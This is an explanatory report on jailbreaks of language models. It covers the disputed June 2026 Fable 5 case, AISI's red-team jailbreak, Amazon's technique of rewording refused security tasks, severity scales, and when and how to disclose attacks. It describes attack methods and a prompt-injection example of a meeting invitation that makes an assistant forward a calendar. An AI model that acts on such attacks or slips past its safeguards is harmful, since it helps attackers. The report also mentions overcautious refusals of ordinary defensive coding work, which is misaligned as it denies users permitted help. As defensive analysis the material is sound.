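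The commitment doesn't show that the jailbreak works. Someone could also publish fifty commitments and reveal only the one that turned out well. Testers can also commit to their definition of "universal" and their stopping point before a test, so that they can't secretly change either afterwards.

The last check is to see whether weaker models can do the same thing. For a harmful task $x$, the gain from a jailbreak is

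$$G(x)=P_{\text{jailbroken}}(x)-P_{\text{available}}(x),$$

the chance that the jailbroken model completes the task minus the chance that the best freely available tool does. If free tools almost always complete it, the gain is close to zero. But a zero on easy tasks says little about hard ones. Suppose a boy shows that the museum's chatbot told him the answer to riddle one, which the museum also prints on its leaflet. The leak did no harm, but the director still needs to know whether the trick works on riddle twenty.

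### What Anthropic claimed at launch

In June 2026 both kinds of claim became a matter for the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards, to a small group of vetted security partners, and released Claude Fable 5, which had those safeguards, to the public. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, and that an outside partner had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful cyber requests and none had worked.

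The system card gives details that make the first claim weaker than it sounds.

| Testers | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak and two narrow ones in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One strategy that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, and no universal jailbreak after about five days with AISI's Boundary Point method |
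| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | No success in about 20 hours |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of short tasks completed |

Participants in the public bounty, which accounts for the thousand hours, attacked a different model. Its safeguards were similar, but their first stage uses the protected model's internal activity as input, so Anthropic had to train a separate version for Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems were not identical and that participants could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

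An outside group can check whether a developer discloses such things. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concerns the quality of the reporting, and its reviewers did not test the models.

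### Did the UK institute find a universal jailbreak?

The UK's AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic printed AISI's statement in the card. Within a few hours, AISI's red team had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team had extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row. The team could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and was still working on that when Anthropic released the model.

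CNAS reports that AISI developed a jailbreak within hours, and Anthropic says nobody found a universal one. Both can be true, depending on what "universal" means.

| Source | What counts as universal | Does AISI's jailbreak qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | It unblocks most or all cyber tasks | Not for long tasks. For single questions, AISI doesn't say what share it got answered |
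| Anthropic's launch post | The claim covers only "long-form agentic tasks" | No |
| Anthropic's statement of 12 June | It unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities | Debatable |
| CNAS | The same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests | Probably, for single questions |

At launch, Anthropic limited its claim about universal jailbreaks to long agentic tasks and mentioned that AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it left out both qualifications and wrote that no testers had found a universal jailbreak. The launch wording fits AISI's findings better. The limit to long agentic tasks also matters because some attackers need only a few answers to single questions.

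Anthropic's definition has also changed. In January, Cunningham and colleagues required answers to all eight of their target questions, while the June card requires success on "most or all" tasks. A null result under the looser June definition is somewhat stronger evidence, but the two results also concern different kinds of harm.

CNAS shortens AISI's statement in the other direction, reporting that AISI extended the jailbreak to agentic workflows but leaving out that this worked only sometimes and never reliably for a complete task. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took doesn't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but they fell short of that for single questions.

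### The public claim that Anthropic disputed

Within days of the launch, an AI researcher claimed in a public post to have jailbroken Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak. According to the company, the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a technique that works on nearly all language models. It said a true jailbreak would also have to bypass the separate classifiers and provide meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

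Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Refusal training is a safeguard, so anyone who defeats it has found a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if every classifier still works. The post could therefore be right about the refusals even if Anthropic is right that its main defence held. Settling whether the answers were dangerous would require a specialist to read them and someone to confirm that Fable 5 wrote them. *Daily Security Review* remarks in *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* that such claims, denials and partial disclosures have become as predictable as model launches.

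### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon made the claim that led to government action. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud supplier, and also a competitor. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon gave officials a report on the night of Thursday 11 June that showed how its researchers had accessed dangerous capabilities of the underlying model.

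The fullest public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She says that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where the researchers had planted flaws, and that Fable 5 refused (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researchers then asked the models to repair the code and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

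Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Willison agrees, arguing that coding models are supposed to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs. Moussouris isn't fully independent, because Anthropic had asked her to review the report (Fortune, 2026). But she also gave details that don't favour the company, including that she found the technique easy and that Fable 5 refused a task under one description and then did it under another.

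A script that tests a repair can also help an attacker, because it may have to trigger the original flaw to show that the repair worked. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris and the government may therefore have been describing the same output, which one side saw as a test and the other as the start of an attack.

### The directive of 12 June

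On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

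Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the government's side, which David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the next day. He said that a partner both the government and Anthropic trusted had got past the safeguards separating the public model from Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government then acted "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. A senior official told Politico, according to IAPP, that the order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

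Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the process. It said that the directive gave no specific details and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. However, the company had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) says a source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard of no national security threat before that. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times in advance and that nobody objected.

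The accounts of Amazon's part conflict too. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about the finding, while the Financial Times understood that he had raised only broader concerns about powerful models. One Politico source suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, but Amazon would not discuss it. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, so it is no easier to check than the evidence about the jailbreak.

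The government's decision can be defended even if the finding was not serious. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without safeguards. Officials had just learned from a competent source that a simple rewording got past one of those safeguards, and nobody could tell them within a few hours how much else the technique could get past. Taking the model down for a few days might reasonably have seemed a small loss compared with the risk of leaving it up.

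The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the finding trivial but still believed that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. He was much more critical of the directive's scope, because it also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass and whose users Anthropic had vetted. He also worried that the directive shut out AISI, a foreign body. AISI had been testing these safeguards, so the directive threatened to exclude one of the few organisations able to check both sides' claims.

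### What the weaker models could do

The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one flaw.

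If those tests are right, the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker almost nothing new. Outsiders with the report could easily check this by running the same code through other companies' models, without special access to Fable 5.

The comparison does not show what the technique could have done with harder code. Amazon's researchers used flaws that other models could find, so the gain was bound to be close to zero even if the technique could do more. thezvi proposes an experiment that would settle the question. It would use real, unpatched code in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the code with Fable 5 and the technique, while others would try with the weaker models. If the first group did no better, the technique would add nothing at that level either. Anthropic's post does not report such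 a test.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It doesn't say how many cases it tried or whether they included reworded versions, and earlier experiments show that variants often get through patched filters more easily than the original attack. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

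The percentage may overstate how much the patch changed. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so a user might get much the same help with the code in Amazon's report from a different model. The classifier would matter more for harder code, where Fable 5 has an advantage over other models.

Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is the most useful independent check in the case, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive and had little reason to favour the company. But the quotation comes from Anthropic, which gave no numbers, methods or list of attacks. FAR.AI's static attacks in July also produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

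### A scale for severity

The dispute lasted 18 days partly because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for rating the severity of flaws. Anthropic has drafted a similar system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It describes the scale as an early draft and has invited researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

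The scale runs from CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "Informational", to CJS-4, which it calls "Critical", with low, medium and high severity in between. Each step up should mean a jailbreak several times more serious. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
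- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in using language models an attacker needs once he knows the technique.
- Discoverability is how easily he can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

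The assessor adds the scores,

$$S=g+b+w+d,$$

and converts the sum into a level. That level is a floor. The assessor can raise it, for example if no fix is available soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is Informational, whatever the other three scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used software. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the severity would have been high because the help was new. If somebody did the same today, the gain would be zero and the level would fall to CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

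Publishing a jailbreak has the opposite effect and raises its score. The retired teacher who found a prompt for the museum's chatbot kept it to herself, so its discoverability was 0. If she posts it on a forum, $d$ rises to its maximum. The other three scores stay the same, because the prompt works on the same riddles and is no harder to use, but the sum rises and may reach the next level. A developer's report of "no high-severity jailbreak" can therefore become false even though the model hasn't changed.

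The low score for secrecy assumes that nobody else has found the technique, which testers can rarely check. A confidential report shows that one finder is keeping quiet, but someone else may have found the same technique and told nobody. This matters most for simple techniques. Amazon's technique would have scored high on discoverability even while its report was private, because the draft gives the highest score to anything so easy to find that it is effectively public.

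The zero rule also makes the rating depend heavily on the judgement of whether a technique gives any capability gain. On Anthropic's findings, Amazon's technique gave none and would be CJS-0, however easy it was to find. If a test on harder code showed even a modest gain, the other axes would count, and the level could rise quickly. The baseline for measuring gain also moves whenever a company releases a better model. If all models improve together, a jailbreak of any one of them may offer little gain over the rest, even as the help available to attackers grows more dangerous.

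### The alternative from CNAS

CNAS also proposed four axes in a paper published on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's axes overlap with Anthropic's but leave out one question and add another.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality: one prompt, many in a domain, or many in several domains |
| How long a task can it sustain? | No separate axis | Depth: a single answer, a conversation, or long agentic work |
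| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks: from available or minor capabilities to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one skilled team to a prompt that anyone can copy |

The depth axis would have helped in June, because an assessor could have recorded that AISI's jailbreak worked for single answers and partly for agentic work without first deciding whether to call it universal. Anthropic's weaponization axis, however, separates a technique that works on the first try from one that needs an expert and many retries. The closest CNAS equivalent is diffusion, which includes how many people can reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS assigns no points and gives no formula for combining its four axes, so two assessors could agree on every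 axis and still recommend different responses.

The larger difference is who assesses the attacks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attacks and judge their severity. The government would then match its response to their findings, which might mean a patch, a check on users' identities or, in the worst case, an end to public access. Anthropic's draft sets out how to score a jailbreak but doesn't require anyone outside the developer to score it.

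### Developers as judges of their own failures

A developer knows more about its safeguards than anybody else and can usually test a reported jailbreak within hours. It also loses money and reputation if the jailbreak is rated "critical". In June, Anthropic decided what counted as a true jailbreak, chose the weaker models for comparison, measured how well its patch worked and then led the drafting of the scale. Its findings aren't wrong just because it filled all these roles, and its comparison with other companies' models is fairly easy to repeat. But Anthropic's posts alone don't show how an assessor with different interests would have scored the same report.

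Government assessors have interests too. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks denied any connection between the lawsuit and the directive. A finder may want publicity or a prize, and in this case the finder was also an investor and a competitor. The simplest remedy would be to have the developer, the finder and an outside institute each score a jailbreak before seeing the others' scores, then publish all three. A large disagreement on capability gain would show which experiment to run next.

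The system card for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, shows how the developer's choice of terms affects a result. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". If "critical" means what it does in the draft scale, this could be true even with any number of jailbreaks one level down. The claim is also narrower than the one Anthropic made in June, because a universal jailbreak that is hard to use and known only to its finder might not reach the top level. To compare the two cards, a reader would need to know the highest level that any jailbreak of Fable 5.1 reached and who assigned it.

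## Choosing how much of an attack to publish

Someone who finds a working attack has to decide how much of it to publish. They could write one sentence saying that a jailbreak exists, or post the complete prompt. More detail lets more people check the claim and repair their own systems, but it also lets more people use the attack.

### Six levels of detail

| What the finder publishes | What a reader can verify | What a defender can fix | What an attacker gains |
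|---|---|---|---|
| That an attack exists, with its success rate | Almost nothing, unless a trusted third party confirms it | Nothing specific, but the developer knows to look | The knowledge that a search is worthwhile |
| Its class, such as role-play or encoded text | Whether the claim is plausible | Weaknesses that turn up when testing against that class | A place to start, which may be enough for an expert |
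| Redacted transcripts | That the model gave a harmful answer, if the transcripts are genuine | Subjects on which the safeguards failed | Little, if the redaction is thorough |
| The method | Whether it works, after rebuilding it | The underlying weakness, on any model | Instructions, for people skilled enough to follow them |
| Code | The reported rates, by running it again | Weaknesses that newly generated attacks expose | New prompts, even after a developer blocks the old ones |
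| Full prompts | That these prompts work on this version | The exact wording at once, and variants with more work | A finished jailbreak that needs no skill |

A full prompt helps the most people on the day it appears, but the developer may block it within a week. Code takes more skill to use but can stay useful for longer, so the danger doesn't rise steadily from the top row to the bottom.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication helps attackers most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people more, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. By the same reasoning, a full prompt helps even unskilled attackers, because they can copy and paste it.

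One researcher needed several weeks to reproduce Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which gives some idea of how long withholding code delays attackers. But that method is unusually complicated, and a simple trick might take only an afternoon to reproduce.

### Reasons to publish

Other researchers can't replicate an attack without enough detail to rebuild it. Derya and Sunar, for example, had to write their own attacks on JBShield because the original paper described its adaptive attack too vaguely.

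Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could misuse their automated attack, but write in their ethics statement that not publishing "would be more dangerous". They argue that without capable public testing tools, people will deploy defences that only appear to work, and real adversaries will expose the weaknesses. Their results support this, since a company choosing a filter from the near-zero attack success rates originally reported could not have known the true rates. They therefore published their findings, their methods and examples of successful attack texts, some of them shortened.

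This argument is stronger for methods than for finished prompts. Somebody testing a new defence needs the search procedure, because a prompt that beat an older filter may not work on it. The risk of publishing also depends on what the attack does. Many of the attacks in the study made an office assistant misbehave in a simulated workplace, and publishing those is less risky than publishing a way past a live system's biological safeguards.

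Publication also pressures developers to fix flaws. Crypto-Gram (2001), a computer security newsletter, recalls that companies left many software flaws unfixed for years, then hurried to release patches once researchers began publishing them. It adds that hackers also read the mailing lists where flaws are published. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "disclosure"* on his blog Schneier on Security, repeats his 2007 view that notifying companies privately is a good idea only as long as full disclosure remains the threat.

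A rough calculation shows when pressure is worth the exposure. Let $n$ be the number of people who can use an attack and $t$ the number of days it keeps working. Publishing raises $n$ and may shorten $t$. If the subscript 0 means silence and 1 means publication, publishing reduces the total exposure only if

$$n_1t_1<n_0t_0.$$

Suppose the retired teacher with the secret prompt for the museum's chatbot has told four friends, and the treasure hunt has 14 days left.

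| What the teacher does | People who know | Days the prompt works | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 14 | 70 |
| Posts it, and the museum patches the chatbot in six hours | 200 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Posts it, and the patch takes two days | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Emails the museum, which patches the chatbot the next day | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The email is by far the best choice if someone at the museum reads it. If nobody does, posting the prompt might be better than silence, but only if the museum then acts within hours. The calculation treats every person-day as equally harmful, which is reasonable for a stuffed walrus but not for a pathogen, because one capable person could be enough to cause serious harm.

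### Reasons to withhold

Pressure achieves little if the developer doesn't know how to fix the flaw. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that exploits models' ability to accept very long inputs. It reports that training the model to refuse such prompts only delayed the problem, because a longer prompt still worked. Checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model was more effective, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

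Companies and researchers disagree about how common such hard-to-fix flaws are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks, because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree, pointing to methods that need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues' experiments with retrained filters support them, at least for the attacks in that study. But AISI doesn't think developers can simply patch Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Someone who finds an attack therefore has to ask what the developer can do about that particular attack.

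Techniques also transfer between models, often better than exact prompts do. If a finder publishes a method as soon as one company has blocked it, attackers can try it on the models of every company that hasn't.

Models with public weights are harder still to fix, because nobody can recall the copies. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of fields includes a similar case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The remedy was to replace the locks, which no company could do for every building at once. In the calculation above, publishing an attack on an open model raises $n$, and $t$ has no limit.

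This objection is weaker when the attacker is skilled. Timm and colleagues point out that someone running an open model can directly manipulate how it generates text, and earlier work showed that they can also remove its refusal training, so a new prompt adds little to what they can already do. The prompt is more useful to a novice who uses an open model through someone else's website, and the method may also work on commercial models, whose weights attackers can't access.

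A model's answers about weapons need separate treatment because they can be dangerous without the jailbreak. If a transcript contains working instructions for making a nerve agent, blacking out the prompt leaves those instructions readable, and patching the model doesn't delete the copies people have already saved. A finder should remove such instructions from anything public, even years after the fix.

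### When does disclosure help defenders more?

*New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) contrasts the programmers' saying that there is no security through obscurity with the soldiers' saying that loose lips sink ships. Swire built a model to explain when each is right. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

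| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell the defenders who need to know | Military: keep it secret |

Swire ranks the model's factors only as high or low, so it doesn't produce a number. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) therefore calls it semi-mathematical.

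The case for open disclosure rests on three assumptions that hold only partly for jailbreaks. One is that disclosure gives attackers little or no help. This is roughly true of a trick that people already trade on forums, but not of a method that took AISI months of research. Another is that disclosure improves the design of defences. It can, but a private report to the developer is often enough. Anthropic, for example, developed its exchange classifier in response to its own testing.

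The remaining assumption is that disclosure spreads good defences to third parties. Swire concludes that defenders benefit most from disclosure when there are many of them, nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and no central authority can put the defences in place. Leading commercial models have few developers, and each can change its system for all users at once, so private reports to them can provide most of the benefit. A new jailbreak of such a model therefore usually belongs in the information-sharing box. The thousands of businesses that run open models fit Swire's conditions for public disclosure much better, since no finder could email them all. A public warning would let those businesses add a filter, although an attacker with a private copy of the model could run it without the filter.

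A related question is how much a published attack should reveal about the defence. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser but which others soon learn to walk round. A hidden camera is different, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

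Attackers can find the limits of a classifier that blocks requests by sending more requests. The rules for reviewing accounts after a conversation are harder to learn this way, so a finder who happens to know them has good reason to leave them out, even when describing how the attack beat the classifier. But the developer shouldn't have the only say about what stays secret. Swire expects companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society.

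Shevlane and Dafoe are more pessimistic about publishing AI research than about publishing software flaws. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

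That reason doesn't apply to most jailbreaks, because developers can change the products they exploit. In this respect, a jailbreak of a commercial model is more like a software flaw than a faked voice. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system, and whether any good defence exists against the resulting harm. They note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. A patch can't undo any real help that a jailbreak has already given somebody with such a virus.

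### What researchers published in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, an attack that uses strings of odd characters, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They found the strings using open models, but the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Their choices about publication differ a good deal from those FAR.AI made three years later.

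| | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | Timm and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | Details to academics and competing companies | Unredacted report to leading developers, and full transcripts to the affected ones |
| Public material | Method, code and complete transcripts | Method and measured effects | Success rates, kinds of technique and two abridged transcripts |
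| Main reasons | The attack was simple, a determined team could find it, and the added harm was small | Faster fixes, a habit of sharing, likely rediscovery, and models not yet capable of catastrophe | To avoid operational details that might help with misuse |

All three gave developers notice, so they differ mainly in what they made public. The release of GCG's code gave researchers a common attack to test against, and they used it to test many of the defences described earlier. It also let them design defences around that particular attack, as with SmoothLLM, but that is a fault in how people used the code, not a reason to keep it secret.

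Some of the older reasons for publishing complete jailbreaks have weakened. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks but that future ones might, and it wanted to deal with jailbreaks before then. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues wrote that models were starting to cross their developers' own thresholds for high risk. Anyone who cites the judgements of 2023 and 2024 to justify publishing a complete jailbreak now needs to account for this change.

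The argument that others would discover an attack anyway also needs care. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication does less harm if attackers would have found the technique themselves. But they reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish it, because every researcher could use that excuse. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. Zou and colleagues were thinking of discovery by teams intent on misuse, which is a legitimate consideration under this rule. Anthropic wrote in its post that someone would probably discover the attack, but didn't specify who.

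Besides abridging its transcripts, FAR.AI labels some components only by number in its chart of how much each one raises the success rate. This is sensible, because knowing which components to combine made FAR.AI's expert much more successful than its random search. The transcripts show what the models were asked and parts of their answers, but not the jailbreak.

Government bodies, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report, stating who they are and why they want it. This allows some replication without giving everyone the details. But FAR.AI decides who counts as established, so a capable newcomer who doubts the results may be unable to check them.

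### A decision procedure

A finder can start from full publication and remove detail where one of these four steps gives a reason to.

1. Judge the severity. Ask what the worst answer would let somebody do that freely available tools would not. If the harm is minor, tell the developer, allow time for a fix, and publish everything. If the answer could help to kill people, keep it out of every public version, whatever the remaining steps show.
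2. Test the fix. After the developer has patched the system, try variants that it hasn't seen. A patch that stops only the original wording doesn't count.
3. Estimate how easily attackers could rediscover the attack. Record how long it took to find, then tell a second team only its class and see how long they need. This is also a direct test of whether publishing the class would give too much away.
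4. Try the attack on other models. Wait for the slowest affected developer before publishing the method, and remember that copies of an open model will never all receive a fix.

For a serious attack, the last three answers decide how much to publish.

| Result of the tests | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Every affected model resists new variants | The method and success rates, with code for vetted researchers |
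| No general fix, easy to rediscover | The attack's existence, class and success rates, soon enough for other defenders to prepare |
| No general fix, hard to rediscover | The attack's existence and success rates, with the details going only to developers and a government institute |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar for researchers in red-teaming programmes. The researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work at a high level once the vulnerability is fixed or a set period has passed. That is a good default for attacks involving weapons, but it is stricter than necessary for many others.

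In one hypothetical finding, a student hides instructions in a meeting invitation that make one company's AI office assistant forward the user's calendar to a stranger. In another, a university team develops an automated search for prompts that get a model to give detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

| Question | Calendar attack | Pathogen attack |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A loss of privacy | Possibly many deaths |
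| Fixability | The company requires approval for new recipients, and 20 unseen variants fail | Two companies block new variants, but a third can't |
| Ease of rediscovery | A second student finds it in an afternoon | The search took five months to develop, and a second team finds nothing in six weeks |
| Affected models | One product | Three commercial models and two with public weights |
| Decision | Publish the method, code and full prompts after the fix | Publish only its existence and success rates |

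The student's full report lets other companies test their own assistants, and it gives attackers little that they couldn't find in an afternoon. The university team sends its method to the three companies, the developers of the open models, and a government institute. The institute repeats the test and publicly confirms the success rates.

The team should rerun the rediscovery test after six months. If a new group then finds the attack in two days, secrecy no longer delays attackers much, and the team should publish the class of attack so that businesses running the open models can add filters. It should still keep the prompts and answers private.

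## Reporting an attack to the developers it affects

A finder who wants to publish after the fix, as the student with the calendar attack did, has to reach the developer first. Software security has a long-established practice for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developers privately, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed delay. This is harder with a jailbreak because some developers have no suitable place to send a report, and others pay for reports only if the finder agrees not to publish.

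### How it works for software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. If a researcher finds a flaw in code that twelve companies use in their routers, CERT/CC can pass the report to all twelve and arrange an embargo, an agreed period in which nobody makes the flaw public. When the companies have released fixes, CERT/CC publishes an advisory that describes the flaw, so that owners know to update their routers.

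According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, embargoes on publishing a flaw traditionally lasted a few months, and the people who found the flaw could still share it privately with other affected parties. The time limit gives a company a reason to act, since the flaw will become public whether or not the company has a fix.

Anthropic sets even shorter limits for flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a target of 30 days for sharing details of critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless there is a compelling security reason to do otherwise.

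### What carries over to jailbreaks

Private notice works just as well for jailbreaks, and the embargo can sometimes be shorter because the developer of a commercial model can update it for everyone at once, whereas many people never update their routers. Since users have nothing to install, an advisory is mainly useful to other developers, who need to check their own models, and to evaluators, whose old results may no longer hold.

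The main difficulty is deciding when a jailbreak is fixed. With an ordinary software bug, a programmer can usually correct the faulty code and confirm that the attack no longer works. But a reworded prompt may still work on a patched model, so the finder and the developer can disagree about whether the embargo should end. They can avoid this by agreeing at the start on a publication date and on a test that uses variants of the attack the developer hasn't seen. Without a date, a developer that never finishes the fix could delay publication indefinitely.

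Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce. In Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company describes well-written reports, some with a clear video, that its staff still couldn't reproduce. They had no way to tell whether the report was wrong, they were doing something wrong, or the model misbehaved only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, the chance that 50 tries all fail is

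$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61,$$

so a conscientious employee would probably reject a genuine report. It would take about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work. A finder should therefore report the success rate and the number of tries, along with the model version and settings.

Several companies may be vulnerable to the same technique, as the twelve router makers were. A router maker can look up whether it uses the faulty code, but somebody has to test a jailbreak on each model to learn whether it works there. When several developers are affected, the embargo has to last until the slowest one is ready, and each additional company that knows about the technique could leak it.

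### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay participants they select for universal jailbreaks that get answers to a fixed set of biological questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt to get all five questions answered in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also runs all year and gives participants free access to a model with the same classifiers as its most advanced public one.

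Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced on 30 June, is open to anyone.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak goes | Maximum reward | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology bounty, by application | $50,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Biology bounty, by application | $35,000 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Cyber programme for Fable 5, open to all | None | August 2026 |
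| Google | Feedback buttons inside its products | None | October 2025 |
| Meta | No place in its bounty, which covers privacy and security flaws | None | July 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | An email address, separate from its bounty | None | February 2026 |

The Meta entry comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Finders should check the current terms because they can change quickly, as when OpenAI doubled its reward within three months.

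The paid programmes cover only biology. OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. An outsider who found a cyber jailbreak like the one AISI found for GPT-5.6 would have had to rely on OpenAI making that exception.

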